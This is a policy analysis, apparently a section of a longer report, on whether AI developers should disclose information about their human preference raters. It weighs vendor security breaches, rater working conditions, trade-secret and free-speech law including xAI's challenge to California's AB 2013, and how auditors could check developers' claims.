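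In *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, Smalley reports that Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected by the compromise of LiteLLM, and that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. In its notice, Mercor confirms the theft of personal data but doesn't confirm the amount Lapsus$ claimed or say whether the intruder took clients' rater instructions or training data.

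Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. By April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions. One alleged that it had monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, and had used recordings of job interviews to train AI. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. If Mercor did share the data, a developer could hold detailed information about raters who don't know its name and so wouldn't know whom to ask for a copy or for deletion.

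The best-known incidents of 2025 were accidental exposures rather than break-ins. Business Insider found that Scale AI had left documents open online, including client manuals and contractors' names and private email addresses. After such an exposure, a published list of vendors would help raters and the public see which developers might be affected. It would also show attackers which vendors to target, although the biggest vendors' clients are often already known.

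### Meta's stake in Scale AI

A vendor's owner can matter as much as its security. In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake. Nguyen (2025) reports in *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* that the stake has no voting rights, but that Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead its new "superintelligence" unit and kept his seat on Scale's board. Scale AI's other clients included some of Meta's direct competitors, who had reason to worry that Meta might learn what they were asking raters to do, and therefore what they were trying to improve.

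Google, Scale AI's largest customer, reportedly planned to cut ties with it. Microsoft and xAI were also reportedly looking to pull back (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's chief financial officer at first suggested that the company would keep working with Scale AI. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed days later that it was leaving. A spokesperson said that the wind-down had begun before Meta's investment because OpenAI needed more specialised data, and that Scale AI had supplied only a small fraction of its needs.

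OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since its models were moving towards tasks that require expert raters. OpenAI may also have had reason to play down its dependence on a company that a rival now partly owned. Either way, OpenAI's departure is weak evidence that the stake drove clients away, and the evidence about Google, Microsoft and xAI comes from anonymous sources.

The deal was front-page news, so the clients learned of it without a disclosure rule. Outsiders still didn't know which developers continued to use Scale AI afterwards, or for what. A bank choosing between two chatbots might want to know that a competitor of one developer part-owned the company training that developer's raters, and so might competition regulators. The vendor's name is useful here only with dates, because a developer that left Scale AI in May 2025 was in a different position from one that stayed until 2026.

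### When rivals share raters

Developers that use the same vendor may also end up with the same mistakes. Suppose a vendor's training leads its raters to reward length, so that 70% of them prefer a long but wrong answer to a short correct one, compared with 40% of other raters. Developer A gets 80% of its judgements from this vendor, B gets half and C gets none. The wrong answer then wins 64% of A's judgements, 55% of B's and 40% of C's, so the reward models of A and B both score it higher than the correct one.

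If developers A and B hired raters through the same vendor, a company that used B's model to check A's would take agreement between the models as reassurance, although much of that agreement came from the same group of raters. If the company knew about the shared vendor, it could use a model whose developer hired raters through a different one. The same problem arises when a developer uses a rival's model as an AI grader.

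Nobody outside the industry knows how often the same people rate outputs for competing developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been clients of Mercor, but that doesn't show that they shared raters. A vendor with tens of thousands of workers can keep its teams separate, and each client can write its own instructions. The Community Alignment study found that leading models' preferences vary less than people's. Shared raters might contribute to this, but developers also train on much of the same web text. An auditor with access to a vendor's records could count how many raters had worked for both companies and how many judgements they had made for each.

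### Whether working conditions affect the ratings

Katya started her second Mercor project on a Sunday evening, with an online briefing 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She had just lost one project without warning, and she kept working until she had to sleep. Tired or anxious people probably rate differently than they do when rested.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose how such conditions could change a model. They distinguish a rater's lasting traits, such as nationality, from the rater's state, which includes mood and attention during the work. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and mark down replies that soon turn to practical help.

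Their basic equation is simple:

share preferring A = p + f × d

Here p is the share of judgements that would favour A without strain, f is the fraction made under strain, and d is the amount by which strain changes the preference for A. If p is 50%, f is 20% and d is 15 percentage points, the share favouring A rises to 53%. This raises the reward gap from zero to 0.12, and reinforcement learning with a β of 5 would raise A's share of the model's answers from 50% to about 65%.

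Hiring more raters won't remove this shift if the new ones work under the same strain, because their errors will be biased in the same direction. Testing the reward model on ratings held back from training won't reveal the shift if those ratings came from the same workforce.

People who share a vendor may also be more alike in their judgements than people chosen at random. To show what this could mean, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey statistics:

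effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of raters, n is the number in each group that shares the same conditions, and ρ measures how strongly judgements within a group are correlated. With 1,000 raters in five groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, the pool gives about as much information as 48 independent raters. With the same 1,000 people in 50 groups of 20, it would give as much as about 345. A developer could therefore report a large number of raters and still depend on a few workplaces. This is a reason to disclose how the work was divided between vendors as well as the vendors' names.

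All these values are illustrative, because nobody has measured f, d or ρ for preference raters, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. Most of the evidence of psychological strain they cite comes from content moderation and safety labelling. They found little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot replies, and none that strain has changed any particular model.

Their paper proposes an audit but doesn't test the hypothesis. The most direct of its five predictions is that raters' preference for validating replies grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Only someone with a developer's or vendor's private data could check that. Their planned pilot study would use public models and 200 prompts to test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. It would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model for which GPT-4o, rather than human raters,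 judged the newly generated comparisons. Even a positive result couldn't show that tired or distressed people had caused the pattern.

Other causes could produce the same style. A company may want its chatbot to be comforting, or users may favour comforting replies in their feedback, as they did flattering ones from GPT-4o. To separate these explanations, an auditor would need the time of each judgement, the length of each shift, and a record of who had moved from labelling abusive material to comparing replies. The vendor probably has much of this information, but it is too detailed and personal to publish, and the case for collecting it currently rests on a plausible but undemonstrated effect.

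### What the Partnership on AI would ask

The Partnership on AI has written five sourcing guidelines for companies that pay people to label data or review outputs, covering pay, pilot projects, matching workers to tasks, instructions, and communication with workers. Its *Transparency Template*, a draft for public comment, turns the guidelines into questions for each project team. For example, a team has to say whether workers earn at least a living wage and whether the rate allows for time spent training, reading instructions and finding tasks. The second question would capture the unpaid hours that an advertised rate leaves out.

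Eight further questions concern the company as a whole. They cover the percentage of workers it hires directly, contracts, or gets through managed services or platforms, and where the workers live. They also cover support for people who see traumatic material, the data the company collects about workers, the harms it found at its vendors, and how it remedied them.

The template doesn't ask for the vendors' names. A company could report that 70% of its raters came through managed services in Kenya and India and that all of them earned a living wage, and readers would have no way to compare this with court records or the raters' own accounts. Names would be most useful alongside the template's other answers, since readers who know only that a company used Mercor can't tell what a particular project paid.

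### What disclosure achieved in other industries

The Partnership on AI suggests that companies with factories could extend their existing supply-chain reports to cover data work. Manufacturing has had decades of outside scrutiny, and researchers have measured some of the results.

In the 1990s, campaigners publicised conditions at Indonesian factories that made clothes and shoes for Nike, Reebok and Adidas. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) found that real wages rose substantially more at the targeted factories than elsewhere. Those factories also had lower profits and investment, and smaller plants were more likely to close, but there was no significant effect on total employment. Nike did not publish its list of factories until 2005, so the study measures the effect of the campaigns, not of a published list. It still shows why it is useful to know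 which brands a supplier works for, because the campaigners put pressure on the brands.

Since 2012, California has required large retailers and manufacturers to disclose what they do about slavery and trafficking in their supply chains, but not who their suppliers are. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (Guoman She, 2022) found that the companies covered did more to check their suppliers and the suppliers' human rights performance improved. The effects were stronger where shareholders and campaign groups put more pressure on the company. This is the best evidence here that a disclosure law can help workers at a supplier, and it suggests that publishing suppliers' names isn't always necessary.

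The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 has a weaker record. It requires large companies to publish an annual statement of the steps they have taken against modern slavery, but a company can comply by stating that it has taken none. An independent review for the government estimated in 2019 that about 40% of the companies covered weren't complying at all, and criticised the lack of penalties. AI developers could easily ignore a duty to write a few paragraphs about raters, like the one in Section 2.6 of the EU template, or meet it without disclosing anything useful.

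Specific figures seem to work better than open-ended statements. A US law required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen et al., 2017) compared these mines with mines that the rule didn't cover. Injuries fell by 13% and safety citations by 11%, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. The companies owned the mines, so they could change conditions more directly than an AI developer can at a vendor. But a developer can still require minimum pay and rest breaks in its contracts, and a yearly figure for each vendor would show whether it had.

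Disclosing vendors' names would probably affect working conditions less in AI than in the clothing industry. An inspector can visit a factory or Sama's office, but not 900,000 freelancers in their homes. Developers can also switch vendors faster than a clothing brand can move production, so they can more easily respond to bad publicity by dropping the vendor.

In April 2026, Sama said it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi after failing to keep a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reports that by November the company was liquidating and had blamed lawsuits in a letter to its creditors. Losing so much work must also have hurt it. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, argues that the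 International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, overlooked the danger of losing a client when it checked Sama.

A rule on naming vendors could reduce this danger by also requiring developers to report when they end a large contract, how much notice they gave and whether they first asked the vendor to fix any problems.

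## The case for commercial secrecy

Developers have commercial reasons to keep facts about their raters private. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape" as one reason for not explaining how it built its dataset or trained the model. The commercial argument is much stronger for some facts about raters than for others.

### What developers say they would lose

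xAI has made the case at the greatest length, in its lawsuit against AB 2013, California's law on summaries of training data. Its *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) begins from the premise that a model is only as good as its data. Developers therefore spend heavily to find data their competitors lack. If a competitor learned where the data came from, it would get the same data and the advantage would disappear. The company gives the example of a legal chatbot. Every developer knows about the courts' own websites, but one that also found a less obvious collection of rulings could build a better product.

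xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods for cleaning and refining them. It adds that customers care how a model performs and that only competitors have the expertise to use such details. In a later filing, *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), it calls its training process "the secret sauce".

These filings are about training data in general and barely mention raters, but much of their argument also applies to rater data. Vendors count as sources of data on xAI's list, the number of judgements in each field counts as dataset size, and rubrics and filters count as methods of refinement. Nothing on the list covers raters' demographics.

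Developers could also fear that competitors will hire away their best raters. xAI made a similar complaint about engineers when it sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching them to acquire trade secrets. A judge dismissed the case because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports that xAI appealed in August.

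The risk of poaching is a weak reason to keep the number of raters in a pool secret. A competitor that learns a developer uses 80 licensed doctors doesn't learn their names, and it can recruit its own doctors by advertising or through a vendor. The risk is greater for a very small group, such as the only three psychiatrists on a project who speak Estonian, because a competitor might be able to identify them.

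Compliance could also burden small firms the most. Suppose collecting, checking and publishing facts about raters costs $100,000 per model. This would add 0.1% to the human data costs of a developer that spends $100 million on such data, but 20% for one that spends $500,000. In practice the gap would be narrower because a small developer has fewer vendors to contact and fewer licences to check, though it also has less power to make a large vendor answer its questions.

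Lawmakers can reduce this burden without exempting small firms. AB 2013 has no size threshold (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), but the EU's template lets small companies list fewer of the websites they copied. A rule on raters could also let small developers report totals only for their largest fields. xAI also complains that the cost of gathering records rises with a model's age, which is a good reason to apply any new duty only to future models.

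### Whether the four items are trade secrets

Article 2 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, adopted in 2016, sets three conditions for a trade secret:

- People who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't easily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- Whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Information has to meet all three. The table applies them to the four items. Instructions are split in two because a general guideline and a full rubric give very different results. These are judgements about typical cases, since no court has ruled on them.

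| Item | Secret? | Valuable because secret? | Reasonable steps? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic totals | Usually | Rarely, since a competitor can't do much with them | Varies | Not a trade secret |
| Credentials | Job adverts reveal the types of expert, but not the share of work in each field | The breakdown by field may reveal a future product | Usually, for the breakdown | Only the detailed breakdown, and only for a time |
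| General guidelines | Partly, if the developer publishes a behaviour specification | Little, if they mostly repeat common aims | Usually, apart from leaks | Some passages |
| Rubrics, worked examples and reference answers | Usually | Yes, because a competitor could train on them | Usually, apart from leaks | Often a trade secret |
| Vendor's name | Often not, for the largest vendors | Little, unless few people know of the vendor | Confidentiality agreements and code names | Rarely a trade secret |

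Rubrics meet the second condition most clearly. Suppose a developer pays doctors $150 an hour to write 10,000 medical rubrics, and each rubric takes two hours, for a total of $3 million. In the *Autorubric* experiment, AI grading cost about $12 for training on some 320 prompts. At that rate, a competitor that obtained the rubrics could use them all for under $400 in grading costs. But if it learned only that doctors had written the rubrics and had put safety above completeness, it would still have to pay its own doctors to write a set.

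A breakdown of raters' credentials could reveal a developer's product plans. If the share of a developer's ratings made by tax lawyers rose from 1% to 12% in six months, a competitor could guess that a tax product was coming. That information would lose most of its value once the product was on sale.

Sharing information with thousands of raters doesn't automatically end its secrecy, because the Directive allows a company to share secrets under confidentiality agreements, but carelessness can. Scale AI, for example, left client manuals open to anyone with a link. A client enforcing its rights would have to show that its own precautions were reasonable even though Scale's weren't.

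Some information is sensitive mainly because it is embarrassing. When Reuters published Meta's rules allowing romantic conversations with children, the company suffered great harm because the public was appalled, not because competitors could use the rules. Meta could still have tried to call them a trade secret, since the Directive's preamble describes commercial value broadly enough to cover information whose disclosure would harm a company's interests. However, Article 5 protects people who reveal misconduct in the public interest.

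Even a genuine trade secret is not exempt from a disclosure law. Article 1 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive preserves EU and national rules that require companies to reveal information, including trade secrets, to the public or to authorities in the public interest. Trade secret law mainly gives a company remedies against people who take or use its secrets unlawfully. EU lawmakers could therefore require developers to publish their rubrics, but they would have to justify the damage to those developers.

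### How the AI Act protects secrets

The AI Act generally protects secrets by restricting what officials do with them, not by letting developers withhold them. Under Article 53(7), any documentation a developer of a general-purpose model hands over, "including trade secrets", is governed by Article 78. That article requires officials to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, keep what they receive secure and delete it when they no longer need it. A developer therefore can't refuse to tell the AI Office which vendors it used just because the list is confidential.

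Companies that build products on the model have weaker rights than officials, because developers can withhold trade secrets from them.

No confidentiality duty can protect the public summary once it is online, so the Commission had to limit its contents. The Act's preamble says the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets. In its notice, the Commission relies on this balance to justify asking for more detail about some sources than others. Developers therefore have to name other companies' private datasets only if those datasets are publicly known.

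Letting developers leave a dataset unnamed unless it is publicly known makes sense when the dataset's existence would tell competitors something new. But it also lets a developer disclose less by hiding its suppliers better. Two developers could buy preference comparisons from the same vendor, and only the one whose purchase the press had reported would have to name the dataset. A rule on raters could avoid this by requiring every developer to name its vendors unless it can explain how a particular name would help a competitor.

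### Compelled speech in the United States

American developers can also object under the First Amendment, whether or not the information is a trade secret. The amendment protects a right not to speak, which extends to companies and to statements of fact. Courts use three main tests to decide whether the government can require a disclosure anyway.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
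|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech outside commerce | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable link to the government's interest, and no undue burden |

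*Zauderer*, the most lenient test, comes from a 1985 case about lawyers who advertised that clients would owe no fee if they lost. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the adverts to say that clients might still owe court costs. Judges disagree about whether the test applies beyond misleading advertising.

The test a court applies depends partly on whether the law requires a company to disclose facts or its views. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), X challenged a California law requiring large social networks to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, because the requirement would force companies to express opinions on contested political subjects. The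 court suggested that California could still inform consumers by asking companies whether they moderated a category, without making them define it publicly.

This is a more serious obstacle to publishing rater instructions than other facts about raters. A requirement for xAI to publish what its tutors treat as "woke ideology" would closely resemble the one the court rejected. By contrast, "Doctors made 90% of the judgements on medical prompts" is a factual statement an auditor can check. Asking whether the instructions cover political subjects falls between the two, but is closer to the kind of question the court said might be acceptable.

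In 2025, the same appeals court was more favourable to disclosure in a case about drug prices. Oregon requires drug companies to explain the main factors behind certain price increases. Morgan (2026), who opposes the law, points out in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that companies have to write a narrative, which the state can publish online even if it contains trade secrets. Oregon's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) says the court upheld the reporting requirement under *Central Hudson* and found that possible publication didn't make the law a taking of property on its face.

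xAI calls the court's reasoning circular. The court treated the reports as commercial speech because they contain information about products on sale, and found a substantial interest in giving buyers that information. Almost any fact about a product would pass both steps. Consumers would like to know, xAI writes, "whether Apple’s suppliers follow the labor laws" and how many hours junior bankers at Goldman Sachs work. Many people would think a law requiring Apple to answer the first question was reasonable, so the example may not help xAI as much as it intends. It does show that a duty to disclose vendors' working conditions would face the same objection.

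The Supreme Court may settle the matter. On 22 June 2026, it asked the federal government whether to hear the drug companies' appeal (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). If the justices took the case and limited the definition of commercial speech to advertising, strict scrutiny could apply to most of what a rater disclosure law would require.

A court can also uphold one part of a disclosure law and block another. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) summarises the Ninth Circuit's ruling of 9 November 2026 on California's climate reporting laws. Large companies must still report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. But the court held that California probably can't make them report emissions elsewhere in their supply chains or publish reports on their climate-related financial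 risks. Lawmakers should therefore make each item in a rater law a separate duty, so that if a court struck down the duty to publish instructions, developers would still have to disclose their vendors and raters' credentials.

### xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013

xAI's lawsuit is the closest test so far of how these arguments apply to AI training. In January 2026, the company asked a federal court in California for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it while the case continued. It made three constitutional claims.

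xAI's first argument relies on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The company argues that the right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret, so forced publication takes the whole property. It also argues that the law fails the usual balancing test, which considers the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic loss and the character of the government's action.

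Two older cases show when this claim is strongest. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing a pesticide maker's data could be a taking if the government had explicitly promised to keep it confidential, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that the law allowed disclosure. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), an appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have led to the publication of cigarette brands' ingredient lists. A full rubric resembles such a list because a competitor could use either to copy the product.

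Developers' expectations matter here because AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before the legislature passed it. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that this could strengthen xAI's claim. A rater law that covered only future models would be safer from such a claim, since developers would know the rules before they hired raters.

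xAI's second claim is that AB 2013 compels speech. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, partly because the law exempts systems for security, aviation and national defence and so, in its view, favours some subjects over others. Sokhansanj finds that argument weak. xAI's third claim is that the law is too vague, because the company can't tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages.

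California replied that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that he accepted xAI could sue because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he found the property claim too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

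The order's passages on speech, as reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), are more balanced. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied *Central Hudson*. He saw nothing political about a consumer wanting to know whether a model had trained on certain medical data, and the same reasoning would apply to wanting to know whether doctors had rated its answers. But he thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning this claim later, because evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

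That possibility makes a disclosure law hard to draft, because a summary general enough to protect secrets may tell consumers too little to serve the state's purpose, while a very detailed one may reveal secrets. The best items to require are therefore those that are useful to readers but of little use to competitors. The matched share is a good example, because it would show a patient whether doctors had judged a chatbot's medical answers without showing a competitor what the doctors had written.

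Bernal also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage, because the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a list of twelve subjects. A form with fixed questions about raters would be even clearer.

xAI appealed. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's description of the summaries as "classic commercial speech". A free-speech organisation has also supported the law. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute argues for a relaxed test when a law helps people get accurate information about commercial products.

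The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision. The district court has paused its proceedings, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary protection, so the ruling may not settle the constitutional questions.

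### Evidence of competitive harm

Several developers have disclosed facts about their raters without any obvious commercial damage. NVIDIA published all four items for one dataset, and Writer described its raters' specialist knowledge. In its 2023 paper on Llama 2, Meta reported collecting more than a million comparisons and described parts of its instructions and the tests it gave to applicants. Google has published its search rater guidelines since 2015 and still dominates search.

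This evidence is biased, because companies choose to publish what they think will do them the least harm. NVIDIA, for example, sells chips, so it benefits when other companies train more models. Meta later stopped disclosing its instructions for creating data, perhaps because it had come to see them as more valuable, or perhaps to avoid criticism.

Leaks are better evidence in one respect, because the companies didn't choose what came out. Journalists have obtained instructions from xAI, Meta, Surge AI and Scale AI's clients. The damage they reported was to reputations and security. There is no public evidence that a competitor improved its model as a result, though a competitor that had copied a leaked rubric would have reason to keep quiet about it.

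The AB 2013 disclosures test xAI's claims more directly. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without apparent difficulty. OpenAI's even mentions human trainers. xAI posted one too, and says in a footnote to its motion that it did so as a precaution and that the disclosure "does not reveal its trade secrets". Although xAI fears that California will demand more, its own disclosure shows that a developer can say something about its data without giving away secrets. But these disclosures are too general to show whether a more detailed one would be harmless.

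Competitors can already learn about one another's raters. Job adverts show which experts a vendor wants and what it will pay them. Scale AI has worked for at least six large developers, so disclosing its name alone would reveal little about where to find skilled raters. A competitor can also have a finished chatbot compare thousands of pairs of answers, then use its choices to work out roughly what its developer rewards. This would reveal the developer's general preferences, but probably not its detailed criteria for a difficult medical case.

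Google's reported plan to leave Scale AI after Meta invested in the company is the best evidence that some of this information is valuable. If Google feared what Meta might learn, it was prepared to protect its projects by giving up a vendor it used heavily. But its relationship with Scale AI was already public, so it needed to protect the content of the work.

Courts have also treated training data as sensitive. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI relied on court orders that classed training data in cases against OpenAI and Perplexity as "Highly Confidential – Attorneys' Eyes Only". Such orders usually let the other side's lawyers inspect the material but not share it with their clients. These orders are good evidence against publishing full datasets, but they also show that outsiders can inspect data that is kept secret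 from competitors.

### Which secrecy claims survive

The commercial case for secrecy is weakest for rater demographics. No developer has publicly explained how a competitor would profit from knowing raters' ages or nationalities. Protecting raters' privacy is a much better reason to limit how much demographic detail developers disclose.

Developers have a good claim to keep a detailed breakdown of their raters' credentials secret while a product is in development. They could publish it when the model goes on sale, since competitors can then see what the product does. The claim doesn't cover how the developer verified qualifications, or how often raters' qualifications matched their work in broad fields such as medicine, law and code.

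Vendors' names should usually be public. If a developer had found a small company with exclusive access to retired aircraft engineers, for example, that company's name might be a real secret, and the developer could reasonably ask to delay disclosing it. A developer has a stronger case for withholding the price it pays a vendor, because competitors could use the figure to bargain and other vendors could use it to set their own prices. It can still publish what raters earn, since that doesn't reveal the vendor's full fee.

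Developers have the strongest claim to secrecy for full rubrics, reference answers and large sets of worked examples, which competitors could feed directly into training. That is a reason to withhold them from the public, but not from an auditor who has to keep them confidential. It also doesn't cover everything raters read. If a developer published its general guidelines, who wrote its rubrics, and which aim takes priority when helpfulness conflicts with safety, a competitor would still have to write the rubrics itself. In the United States, a law requiring developers to publish their guidelines on political subjects might fail under *X Corp.*, even if the guidelines contained no trade secrets.

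## Who should receive the information and how it could be checked

A developer could publish some information about its raters and show the rest, such as full rubrics, only to someone who will keep it confidential. In both cases the reader has to trust the developer's account. A company that says doctors made 90% of its medical judgements may have counted honestly, counted carelessly or been misled by a vendor.

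### The public, a regulator or an auditor

If the developer publishes the 90% figure, few patients will read it. A hospital choosing between two chatbots might read it, and could write it into its contract so that the developer would be liable if the figure were false. Journalists and researchers could compare it with other companies' figures.

The raters would be among the best-informed readers, since anyone who judged cardiology answers without medical training would have reason to doubt the figure. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, expect that complaints from data workers, vendors or consumers may be needed to prompt checks on claims like this. But raters who know a project only by its code name can't tell whether a published figure is about them, so the developer would have to tell them which model they had worked on, at least after the work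 ended.

Most readers can't check what developers publish. Publication also gives developers a reason to be vague, as most were in their EU summaries, because anything precise can be used against them.

A regulator bound by confidentiality could ask for more, including names, licence numbers, pay records and complete instructions, and could fine a developer for a false answer. The EU's AI Office can already request some of this. But outsiders wouldn't know whether officials had asked or had understood the reply. A regulator with too few staff might never read the documents, and one with a political agenda might use them to pressure developers.

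An independent auditor could read the same records and publish only its findings, for example that doctors made 71% of the medical judgements it sampled, not 90%. The hospital could act on that without seeing any doctor's name, and a regulator could use it to decide which company to investigate. But an auditor can't fine anyone. Without legal backing, it sees only what the developer agrees to show, and it may soften its findings if it hopes to be invited back.

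### Three gaps in transparency policy

Shen and colleagues, all at Stanford, argue that laws on AI training data suffer from three fallacies. They complain that legislators tend to treat disclosure as an end in itself. They don't oppose transparency, and some of them also work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

The first problem Shen and colleagues identify is a specification gap, meaning that the information a law requires doesn't serve the law's purpose. For example, an auditor needs all the training data, or a large random sample of it, to judge whether it represents a population, and no existing law grants that access. Even representative data can produce a biased model, because a developer can give some examples more weight during training. Shen and colleagues list vendors, contracts and details of data workers among the things developers could disclose, but they name no law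 that requires disclosing any of them.

A law that demanded "information about raters" without specifying a purpose would probably get the facts that were easiest to collect. If legislators want to protect patients, they should ask what share of medical ratings is done by people with medical training, not just the number of doctors. If they want to protect workers, they should ask what raters earn per hour once unpaid time is counted.

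The second problem is weak enforcement. Campaigners often compare AI disclosure to nutrition labels on food, but Shen and colleagues think the comparison should worry them. When the FDA tested random samples of food in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

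Competitors sometimes challenge false or misleading claims in court. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, to sue Coca-Cola over the labelling of a pomegranate drink. At the time, a federal agency was challenging POM's own health claims. An AI developer could perhaps sue a rival that lied about the doctors among its raters, but it might hesitate if suing meant opening its own records.

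Penalties can also be too small. California would probably have to enforce AB 2013, its law on training data summaries, through its general unfair competition law, which caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer may choose to risk a small penalty rather than publish something that helps a copyright owner sue it. Similarly, a company that had underpaid thousands of raters would have good reason to risk the penalty and keep its wage figures private.

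Some facts about raters are also hard to verify even with good enforcement. For example, no register lists people's political opinions, and no one can check anonymous survey answers with the people who gave them. Shen and colleagues advise against requiring disclosures that no one can verify unless the law also creates a way to verify them. Under that advice, a rule about raters' politics or religion could at most require the developer to run its survey in a set way and keep the anonymous answers.

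### When disclosure changes behaviour

The third gap is between disclosure and its effects. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 transparency policies for *Full Disclosure* (2007) and concluded that such policies work only if people get the information when they are making a decision and it changes what they choose. The company then has to notice the change and respond as the law intended. Restaurant hygiene grades are one of the successes they describe. Diners see the grade in the window before going in, and a restaurant with a bad grade can notice that it is losing customers.

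Information about raters is more likely to matter in tender documents than on a web page, because a government agency or hospital compares bids before it signs a contract, while someone opening a chatbot on a phone has no similar stage at which to compare products.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that most people neither understand nor use the information that laws force companies to give them. Shen and colleagues cite the 50 or so forms that accompany a US federal home loan, which overwhelm borrowers and haven't stopped predatory lending. This is a strong argument against expecting chatbot users to study raters' credentials, but a weaker one against disclosure to people who read such material for a living. Too much information can overwhelm specialists as well.

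Disclosure also has little effect if buyers have no alternative. If every leading developer used the same few vendors on similar terms, a hospital that disliked those terms couldn't avoid them by switching chatbots. Companies may also respond by declaring too much. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company was less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. A developer could likewise name every vendor it had ever paid and every country where a rater might live.

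Shen and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Each law should have a clear goal and ask only for what serves it.
- Companies should report in a common format on a shared website.
- One agency should be responsible for enforcement, with enough staff and with penalties that match the violation.
- Where public money is short, the law should help private litigants, journalists, researchers and other intermediaries to analyse the disclosures.

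The last proposal favours an auditor over the public as the main reader of detailed records. This also fits Ben-Shahar and Schneider's findings, because a hospital is more likely to use one sentence from an auditor than a 60-page filing from a developer.

### How an auditor could check a claim

An auditor would probably start with contracts, because they show whom to ask. The developer's contracts name the vendors, and the vendors' contracts name the recruiters and subcontractors. The contracts also record which qualifications the developer paid for. Vendors have no duty to show their records to an outside auditor, so the developer would have to include a right of inspection in each contract before the work began.

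Payroll records can help show who did the work. Suppose a vendor billed for 20,000 hours of medical rating and paid doctors for 12,000 of them. If everyone worked at the same speed, doctors made 60% of the judgements. To have made 90%, they would have had to work six times as fast as the other raters. The records won't reveal whether a doctor sold their account to someone else, because the payments would still be in the doctor's name.

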